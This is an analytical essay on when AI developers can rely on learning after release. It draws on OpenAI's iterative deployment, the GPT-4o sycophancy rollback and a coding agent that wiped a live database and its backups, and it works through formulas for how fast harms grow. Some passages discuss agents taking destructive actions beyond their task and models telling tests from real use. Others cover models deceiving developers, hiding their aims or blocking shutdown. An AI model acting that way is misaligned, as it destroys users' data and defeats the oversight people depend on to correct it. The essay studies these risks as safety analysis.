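# Response windows: which AI harms can be left to learning after release

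## What a response window is

A response window is the time available for stopping a harm that an AI system causes. It opens when the harm begins and closes when the harm passes a tolerable level or becomes irreversible. A window may last months or only seconds, and its length bears on a choice that developers make, knowingly or not, about each harm they can foresee. They can test the system and add safeguards before release until the risk is acceptable, or they can release it, watch how it behaves in use, and correct what goes wrong. The second approach is called post-deployment learning, and OpenAI has built a release policy on it under the name iterative deployment.

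Every developer will have to learn about some faults in its models after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for handling incidents with advanced models, that some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users, and that some build up slowly. They also note that users find ways to get more out of a model than its developer tested, for instance by connecting it to other software. The open question is which harms a developer may deliberately leave to be discovered after release.

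Release also happens repeatedly, because developers keep replacing the model behind a product while the product keeps its name. Each replacement is a model update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one new model. In about a year, OpenAI made five such major updates to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. An update can therefore introduce a harm into a product that has behaved well for months.

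Some of these products are agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. A chatbot produces text that a person reads and may ignore, but an agent can send the message, change the file or run the command itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, includes only systems that make consequential decisions without continuous user input, break a broad goal into smaller ones, choose their tools, and can write to a computer.

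### The basic test

The response window and the response time both start at onset, the moment when the harm, or the activity that leads to it, begins. Response time ends when someone has stopped the harm, so it includes noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, deciding what to do and putting the correction into effect. A developer can leave a harm to post-deployment learning only if the response time is comfortably shorter than the response window.

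Engineers who design industrial plant make the same comparison. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. The system should be quick enough to avert the event even under worst-case conditions. According to *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), the common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of this period. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary, but explains that a margin is needed because safety systems slow down as they age, as valves stick and sensors foul. If a response initially takes half the available time, its duration can grow by about 7% a year for ten years before it becomes too slow. A much smaller margin is enough where nothing in the system is likely to foul.

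AI developers' responses can be slow for different reasons, such as a fault surfacing at a weekend or a complaint landing in the wrong queue. The window can also shrink. If ten times as many people use a product, a harm that affects a fixed share of them reaches the tolerable level in a tenth of the time. Half is a sensible starting point for AI too, though nothing establishes it as the right figure.

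Dearden starts timing when a reading crosses the level that triggers the plant's safety system, because the original failure may have no clear date. That works if a pressure gauge was in place before the pressure rose. An AI developer often has no such measure of the harm, and the wait before anyone notices it can make up most of the response time. For AI harms, timing therefore has to start at onset, even if the developer can only estimate when that was.

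Suppose a company sells online shops two AI products, a support chatbot and an agent that maintains the shops' databases. One team monitors both by reading the complaints and a sample of the previous day's logs each morning. It usually fixes faults within three days after they start.

After an update, a retailer's chatbot starts telling shoppers they have 60 days to return goods when they have 30. Twenty shoppers a day get the wrong answer, and honouring it costs the company $30 each time, or $600 a day. If the company can stand a loss of $18,000, the response window is 30 days. With a response time of three days, the company uses a tenth of the window, apologises and pays $1,800.

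The agent also has a fault: when it meets a storage error, it sometimes deletes a shop's database along with the backups. The response window for that shop lasts only as long as the command takes to run, perhaps a few seconds. Even a response in three minutes, rather than three days, would come too late. The team therefore fails the test, although it is as competent and watchful as it was with the chatbot. It has to deal with this harm before release, for example by denying the agent permission to delete anything.

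The team can still learn from the first deletion and withdraw the agent before it reaches a second shop. Whether that is soon enough depends on what counts as "tolerable" harm. A company with a thousand customers might tolerate one lost database, in which case its window would last until the next loss, but the owner of the lost database would not consider even that one tolerable.

### Why speed alone does not settle it

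A deletion much like the invented one happened in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the data. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access key on the user's machine that happened to open everything in the account. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately.

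Railway nevertheless recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Railway staff already knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about data that disappeared on 13 April, an employee had told another customer that deletion through that interface was immediate and permanent. An agent can still issue the same command just as fast, but the window for undoing it is now two days. A business whose live database vanishes will usually notice within minutes, because its service stops, so it now has ample time to respond, though it still suffers an outage. Other victims have fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped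 a finished season from a production server, leaving a show that could not air.

Even a slow harm can go uncorrected if nobody is looking for it. Suppose the refund chatbot wrongly tells one shopper in fifty that they have no claim. Most of them believe it and go away. The team receives no complaints, and the sampled logs look polite and plausible. If shoppers have a year to claim, the window is a year long, but the response time may well be longer because nobody has started to respond. O'Brien and colleagues concede that some risks of released models never show up as clear incidents, and they doubt whether their own toolbox of corrections would work against those risks.

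A single update can also cause several harms with different response windows. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. By Sunday the fault was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The response time, counted from the start of the rollout, was about five days. That is quick enough for tiresome flattery, but if someone acted rashly on the model's encouragement on the Saturday, the window for that harm may have closed before OpenAI knew anything was wrong.

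OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a criterion close to the basic test. The framework lists the dangers for which the company wants safeguards ready in advance, and a danger must meet five conditions to be included. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harms must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel them at once or that no feasible measure can put them right. In the April 2025 version, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five. The other conditions narrow the list, however. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a deleted customer database falls far short. Requiring a danger to be measurable also tends to exclude slow harms that nobody knows how to measure.

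### Who makes the judgement, and what they can do after release

The developer judges first, since it decides whether to release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company now also has obligations under Californian and European rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks to meet them. That document covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories that the 2025 framework tracks.

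After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can choose from many corrections. O'Brien and colleagues sort restrictions on access into five kinds, from blocking single users to full shutdown, and also discuss repairs and warnings. The table adds the rollback that OpenAI used in 2025.

| Correction | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Shuts out particular users, or admits only approved ones | People who reach the model through another company's product are hard to identify |
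| Cap use | Limits prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Slows a harm without ending it |
| Restrict features or uses | Filters outputs, withdraws tools, limits autonomy, forbids high-stakes uses | Can break products that rely on the feature |
| Patch | Retrains or otherwise alters the model to remove the fault | Takes time and testing, and can introduce new faults |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier version | Fails if the earlier version has the same fault |
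| Shut down | Withdraws the model entirely | Cuts off everyone, including users whose safety depends on it |
| Warn | Tells customers, other developers and authorities | Leaves the action to them |

O'Brien and colleagues divide these measures into containment, which stops a harm from spreading, and remediation, which repairs the cause. If a user has designed a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, disabling the account may contain the harm. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed and the response window has closed. Even a quick correction can then, at best, make a repetition less likely.

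Correcting a product also gets harder as more customers rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate longer once a model is built into their customers' systems. They advise developers to sign contracts that let them restrict a model, and to have customers keep a fallback. For failures that happen too fast for people to respond, they suggest automatic restrictions, like the trading halts on stock exchanges.

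Organisations that deploy AI systems are often closer to the harm than the developer is. According to Bengio and colleagues, they can, among other things, monitor inputs, outputs and a model's written reasoning, filter content, flag odd activity and shut the system down. They can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. An organisation that gives an agent its access keys can revoke them without waiting for the developer. Firms further along the chain can also help, as Railway, a hosting company, did when it lengthened the window for deletions.

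Outside evaluators can keep testing a released model, warn the public, and check a repair before the developer restores service, but they cannot alter the model. Regulators can demand information or changes, within their legal powers. The company that built a system is nearly always the one that can change it, and regulators mostly change the rules for later cases. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found technical changes to the AI system in 112 incidents, about a tenth of those it examined, and companies initiated 109 of them. This count probably misses repairs that companies never announced. Regulators and government bodies led 54 changes to law or policy, compared with 29 to which companies contributed.

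### When the weights are public

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot block accounts, read logs or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights. Websites that host the files can remove them, which deters casual users, but other copies survive. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and calls for tools that trace harmful models to their origin. O'Brien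 and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable.

Publishing a model lets many more people study it, and they may find a flaw sooner than the developer would. But someone still has to respond to the flaw, and the remaining options are mostly warning people, removing the model from hosting sites, and whatever the providers of large-scale computing can do to spot and cut off harmful uses on their own machines. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, without the benefit of open study.

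A developer that keeps its weights private also faces this problem. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a company withdraws a dangerous capability from its own service, users may find something similar within months in an open model, which no one can withdraw.

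## The argument for releasing and learning, and what it assumes

OpenAI defends iterative deployment as a way of making AI safer, and not merely as a way of getting products to customers. Its argument has six premises:

1. Tests before release cannot foresee everything people will do with a system.
2. Real use reveals what the tests missed.
3. Each release is a small step from the last.
4. The harms that appear early are therefore small, and the developer can correct them.
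5. What the developer learns carries over to stronger systems.
6. Meanwhile, society has time to adapt.

These premises can all be true of one harm and false of another from the same model, so a developer has to check the argument for each harm rather than once for the whole release.

### From GPT-2 to a general policy

OpenAI was releasing models in steps before it had a name for the practice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. Jack Clark, its policy director, explained that people might use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. He called the decision "an experiment", according to The Next Web. That August, OpenAI released a version half the size of the full model. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported at the time that some researchers thought withholding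 the full model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

In its six-month review, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that synthetic text could convince human readers. In November it published the full model, including its weights. Larger language models had come out by then, but OpenAI wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

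By 2023 the practice had become a general policy. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for a tight loop of rapid learning and careful iteration. He added that the company would change course if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. In April the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that research and testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

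OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) added a theory of how AI progresses. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practise for it, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as an example of this approach. It now sees progress as continuous, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one. The company still held this view in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which repeats that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

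### Whether the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports objections to this history from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 release. He says that nobody's caution in 2019 was based on expecting a leap, and that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. His account is supported by OpenAI's statements from 2019, in which the company gave misuse as its reason for holding back and presented the release as an experiment from which others could learn.

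OpenAI may still have been too cautious. Looking back on the episode, Clark compared AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that GPT-2 did nothing terrible. But he argues that nobody knew that beforehand, and that the point of releasing in steps is to find out while the developer can still turn the system off. GPT-2 fits that description only in part, because OpenAI was publishing weights and could withhold the next size up but not recall the sizes already released.

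Brundage worries more about the burden of proof, because he reads the 2025 post as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That rule might be tolerable for a slow harm, since evidence builds up while there is still time to act. But when a harm is complete within seconds, developers won't have good evidence until it has happened.

### Trial and error before AI

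*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the classic defence of learning from mistakes. It opens with two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). In the second, which Wildavsky calls anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He usually prefers resilience, the ability to recover from errors and do better afterwards.

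Wildavsky traced most improvements in medicine, public health and product design to trial and error, according to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers. A regulation that fixes today's safest practice therefore also blocks safer ones that might be found later. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Wildavsky did not change his mind after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written within days of the accident, he insisted that accidents show risk to be a part of life.

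Yet Wildavsky, the best-known advocate of trial and error, never claimed that it suits every danger. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe. There, they write, people must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Wildavsky left open how to recognise such exceptions. One way is to compare response time with the response window.

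David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold together. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) advised people to make decisions that they can reverse and correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. He named competition, long lead times and scale among the things that make a mature technology rigid.

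Iterative deployment may help with Collingridge's dilemma, because a developer that releases a system early learns about its effects while it is still easy to change. As more people use the system, someone is likely to notice a fault sooner, but customers also come to depend on the system, which slows the correction. A developer therefore gains from early release only if it learns faster than its customers become dependent.

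### What tests miss and what use reveals

Few people would deny that tests are incomplete, but there is disagreement about what to do about it. Mowshowitz finds it strange for a developer who is very unsure whether a system is safe to "embrace" that uncertainty by deploying the system, especially if the deployment cannot be undone. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that the policy was an excuse to release things without first sandboxing them properly.

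OpenAI answers that it assesses its models both before and after release. It also expects to test some riskier models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. That is a fair reply, but it means public release is only one source of evidence among several, and users don't need to discover faults that a developer could have found in a sandbox.

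Real use doesn't reveal everything either. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from the ordinary engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The loop breaks if nobody sees what goes wrong, and John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), describes several ways this can happen.

Training can hide a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They make the program fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers have as many problems as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, has the same effect. It removes the faults that raters notice and favours those that they overlook.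 The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is at least consistent with this, since flattery is a fault that many people enjoy.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. People would eventually learn from experience to ask that question, but by then the plans would be widely available.

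Some feedback takes too long to arrive. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of the fuel would have shown its long-term effects on people, which became clear after decades of use by whole populations. For some other goals, there is no good measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter, but not how to help the voter decide well, because no result shows which advice was good. Wentworth takes this point from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

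Wentworth's examples show that feedback can fail, not that it usually does. OpenAI did recognise GPT-4o's flattery within days. Developers can also improve their feedback. The company whose chatbot wrongly turns away shoppers could find the fault without any complaints by checking a sample of refused claims against the shop's policy. But it would first have to suspect that the chatbot might be refusing valid claims, and in the fusion generator example nobody suspected the problem.

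### Small steps and correctable harms

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would be like that. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases of sudden change, by which he means a point where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats.

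Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thinks the record looks smoother. His *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes growth in capabilities as continuous, though exponential, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He cites measurements by the evaluator METR in which the length of task AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. At that pace, task length differs by about 12% between models released a month apart and by a factor of four between models released a year apart. By November 2026 METR had found a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Growth can be smooth while the step between two releases is large, and the developer sets the size of that step by choosing when to release.

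The harm can also change greatly when the model changes little or not at all. If a developer lets an existing chatbot run commands on customers' machines, months of experience with its text will have taught the developer little about what it might delete.

Barak expects accidents to grow visibly, with many lesser failures long before any catastrophe. That is plausible for harms that scale with capability, such as help with hacking, because models can assist a novice before they can replace an expert team. But the lesser failures still harm people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the policy "reckless experimenting on the public".

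It is not enough for the harm to be small, either, because the developer must still be able to correct the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from space travel in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake. An AI fault that disables monitoring, deletes backups or blocks a shutdown would have the same effect.

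OpenAI guards against such failures by stacking several defences, so that all of them would have to fail at once. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose four defences each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are independent, one action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if whatever defeats one also defeats the rest, one in ten does. Mowshowitz fears something close to the second case for very capable models, because the skills needed to get round one defence mostly work against the others. He accepts that a developer can fail early and recover when the problem is one of many kinds of misuse or a strange but innocent malfunction.

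### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky's main argument, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that developers will lack experience where they need it most. An AI far more capable than people, if it had the wrong goals, could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Its developers must therefore succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", with only what they have learned from weaker systems that could not have killed everyone. Some problems may appear only once a system has options that the weaker ones lacked. For instance, a system might behave well to deceive its developers until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Developers could try to provoke such problems early in the laboratory, but only the ones they had foreseen.

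His argument allows that earlier systems may teach us something and that disaster may come gradually. His 2026 essay compares the situation with Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993 after eleven months in flight. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics very well. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly into the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth would not have faithfully reproduced those conditions. AI adds a further difficulty, because the system itself may notice that conditions have changed. A stranger's having once looked after ten dollars is no reason to trust him with a billion, because he can work out which sum is worth stealing.

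Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but thinks researchers can learn a great deal before it. They can study deception in weaker models and keep training a system as its abilities grow, so that it never has to cross one enormous gap. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in less dangerous but similar enough conditions.

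Barak doubts that a model could form hidden aims, never act on them where anyone might notice, and leave the decisive move to a successor several generations later. One commenter on Barak's post describes how this might happen. Suppose models above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and taking control requires a much higher level. Researchers could then detect hidden aims only in models below the first level, and would have to trust that what they learned from those models applied to more capable ones.

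The two sides disagree about how much carries over, and neither has measured it. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, since it weakens the link between how a model behaves under observation and how it behaves otherwise. Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. That concession counts against relying on the market for lessons.

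For most harms, none of this matters. A company can correct a chatbot's refund policy without understanding superintelligence. But a developer that relies on lessons carrying over to a system that could escape its control needs evidence in advance that they will, because if they don't, it will find out too late to act.

### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI says gradual release lets people engage with the technology and adjust to it as it develops. Barak adds that a society with better AI is also better at defending itself. Holding a model back may also achieve little. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 within six months, and by 2024 Willison put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20.

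Mowshowitz points out that releases also reduce the time available to adapt. He thinks ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a large increase in interest and spending on AI. Releasing a model may also help competitors copy it, and encourages them to release their own as soon as they are ready. The public gets experience with the current system sooner, but may also face the next one sooner. Neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz estimates which effect is larger. Extra time also protects people only if they use it, for example to patch software or teach staff to recognise a new kind of fraud.

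### The conditions a harm must meet

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI agrees that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and relies on its Preparedness Framework for hard trade-offs. Since that framework covers only the most serious dangers, a developer has to set its own stopping point for less serious harms.

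The argument for releasing and learning applies to a harm only if the answer to every question below is yes. If any answer is no, the developer should deal with the harm before release or change the release until the answer is yes.

| Condition | Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real use is needed to find it | Would reasonable tests before release have missed it? | An agent whose access key plainly allows it to delete backups |
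| Real use will reveal it | Will someone who can act see the signs and recognise them? | Shoppers who believe a false refusal and go away |
| The step is small | Does experience with the last release limit how bad this can be? | A chatbot that gains the power to run commands |
| Early cases are tolerable | Could those who suffer the first cases recover from them? | A business that loses its only copy of its data |
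| There is time | Is the response time comfortably shorter than the response window? | A pathogen design that a user circulates before anyone notices |
| Correction stays possible | Will the developer still control the system, and will its means of correction still work? | A model with published weights |
| The lesson carries over | Will the correction still hold in the next system and in new conditions? | A model that behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from misbehaving |
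| Someone will stop | Has the developer decided in advance what evidence would make it pause or withdraw the system? | A company that waits for overwhelming proof of danger |

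## Estimating how fast a harm grows

To estimate a response window before release, a developer has to judge how large a harm will be at the start, how large it can get before it is intolerable, and how it will grow in between. The pattern of growth is easy to misjudge. Suppose a fault has affected 100 users after one week and 200 after two. If it affects another 100 users every week, the total after ten weeks will be 1,000. If the total doubles every week, it will be 51,200.

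### Four shapes of harm

| Shape | How the harm grows | Length of the response window | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single complete event | All at once | The time the event itself takes | An agent deletes a database |
| Steady accumulation | By about the same amount each day | Tolerable total ÷ amount per day | A chatbot misquotes a returns policy |
| Exponential spread | By the same proportion in each period, because every affected system affects others | Doubling time × number of doublings to the tolerable size | A program copies itself from machine to machine |
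| Threshold | Hardly at all until something crosses a limit, then very fast | Distance to the limit ÷ speed of approach | Agents overload a server |

Harms that begin only past a threshold are the hardest to predict. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers' agents send it 800, with the rate rising by 20 each day. No requests fail for the first ten days. Then some do, and the agents retry them, which adds to the load and may bring the server down within minutes. A team that counts failed requests will get no warning during those ten days, so it needs to track spare capacity instead.

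The same harm can have two response windows, and the developer should work out both. When an agent deletes a shop's database, the harm is complete at once for the shop, but for the developer it adds to an accumulating total.

### Harms that spread

Let N₀ be the number of affected systems at onset, T the doubling time, and t the time since onset. After one doubling time the number is 2 × N₀, after two it is 4 × N₀, and in general

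N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N(t) is the number at time t. Let L be the largest number the developer can tolerate. The harm reaches L when 2^(t/T) equals L ÷ N₀. The logarithm to base 2, written log2, gives the number of doublings that produce a given increase, so log2(8) is 3. Applying it to both sides gives t/T = log2(L ÷ N₀), and therefore

longest tolerable response time = T × log2(L ÷ N₀)

Growth from 10 affected systems to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings (log2 of 1,000 is 9.97). The developer therefore has about 100 days to respond if the doubling time is ten days, about ten hours if it is one hour, and about 85 seconds if it is 8.5 seconds. A team that needs three days to respond can act in time only in the first case.

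Tolerating more harm adds little time to respond. If the developer could accept 100,000 affected systems instead of 10,000, it would gain only 3.3 more doublings, or 28 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. Halfway through the original window, the harm has reached only about 316 systems, or 3% of the 10,000 limit. A team that responds by then will prevent nearly all the damage, but it has to act while the signs still look minor.

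Dividing the time between two counts by log2 of the later count over the earlier one gives an estimate of the doubling time. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent formula in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus*, a study of an outbreak of a virus related to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Confirmed cases rose from 8 to 1,406 between 14 May and 30 June 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 47 days, or one every 6.3 days.

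### Harms that accumulate

For a harm that accumulates, the developer often learns of the fault from users' reports. Five quantities then determine how much harm occurs:

- p is the chance that a single use causes harm.
- V is the number of uses per day.
- r is the reporting probability, the chance that a harmful event reaches someone who records it as one.
- k is the number of reports the team needs before it raises an alarm.
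- D is the number of days from the alarm until the correction has taken effect.

If people report one event in 100, then on average 100 events happen for each report. More generally, 1/r events happen for each report, so k/r events happen before the alarm. Harmful events occur at a rate of p × V per day, so another p × V × D happen while the team finds the cause, decides what to do and corrects it. Adding the two gives

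expected harm = k/r + pVD

A fault that causes harm once in a million uses will cause 100 harmful events a day in a product used 100 million times a day. If r is 1% and the team waits for five reports, the alarm comes after five days on average, with 500 events expected by then. A correction that takes another four days adds 400, so the response time is nine days and the expected total is 900 events.

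The first term, k/r, contains neither V nor p. If the developer rolls the product out to a tenth as many users, 500 harmful events still occur before it has five reports, but the reports take 50 days to arrive instead of five. The table shows how other changes compare.

| Change | Events before the alarm (k/r) | Events after the alarm (pVD) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| A tenth as many uses per day | 500 | 40 | 540 |
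| Correction in one day instead of four | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Reporting probability of 10% instead of 1% | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| A tenth as many uses and a reporting probability of 10% | 50 | 40 | 90 |

If the developer can tolerate only 400 harmful events, neither a slower rollout nor an instant correction is enough, because the developer will probably still be waiting for its fifth report when the harm passes that level. It has to make reports more likely, act after fewer of them, or find the fault some other way. A slower rollout does give it more days to look for the fault, for example by checking logs. But a small trial can easily end before anyone reports anything. A trial of one million uses would produce one harmful event on average, and the chance of any report is about 1%.

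The 500 is an average, and the fifth report could easily come after 300 events or after 700. The formula also assumes that reports arrive immediately and that staff can tell them from ordinary complaints. If each report takes two days to reach the team, another 200 events happen in the meantime.

When a harm spreads, the delay after the alarm multiplies the damage instead of adding to it. The total is then roughly k/r × 2^(D/T). With the same five reports and four-day correction, a harm that doubles every day would grow from 500 events to 8,000.

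### When tests find no failures

The accumulation formula requires a value for p, the failure rate, but a developer whose tests have all passed has no failures from which to calculate it. The developer can still work out how high p might be. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If p were any higher, all n tests would pass less than one time in 20.

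This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. If an AI product passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

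In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a more realistic estimate than the upper limit. For n = 3,000 clean tests, that is one in 7,500. This estimate is more useful for comparing two products, but the upper limit is safer for deciding whether a harm can be left until after release, because users are the ones harmed if the decision is wrong.

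In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) further trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret passwords or keys without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original model nor the retrained one failed, so the test could not show whether the extra training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

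Their method needs fewer runs because it deliberately makes the failure more common. It shifts the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to the safety training, measures the failure rate in the shifted model, and extrapolates back to the normal model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires access to the model both before and after the safety training, which the developer has but an outside tester of a closed model usually lacks.

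The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the rate stays the same, and that testers recognise every failure. Testing 3,000 variations on one question gives much weaker evidence than testing 3,000 unrelated questions. Comparisons between models also depend on whether the developer counts gibberish, failures to refuse, or only plainly harmful answers as failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares two open models. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers, while Gemma almost never did but failed to refuse about 14% of the time.

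The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Even if they do, a few unusual requests may account for most of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. To address this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to each request. The highest of these chances rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method still requires test requests that are typical of real ones. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would undermine both this method and the rule of three.

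### Four fast failures

Computer networks and automated markets have already had failures that moved faster than the people in charge could respond. None of the four below came from a language model, but their timings illustrate the arithmetic.

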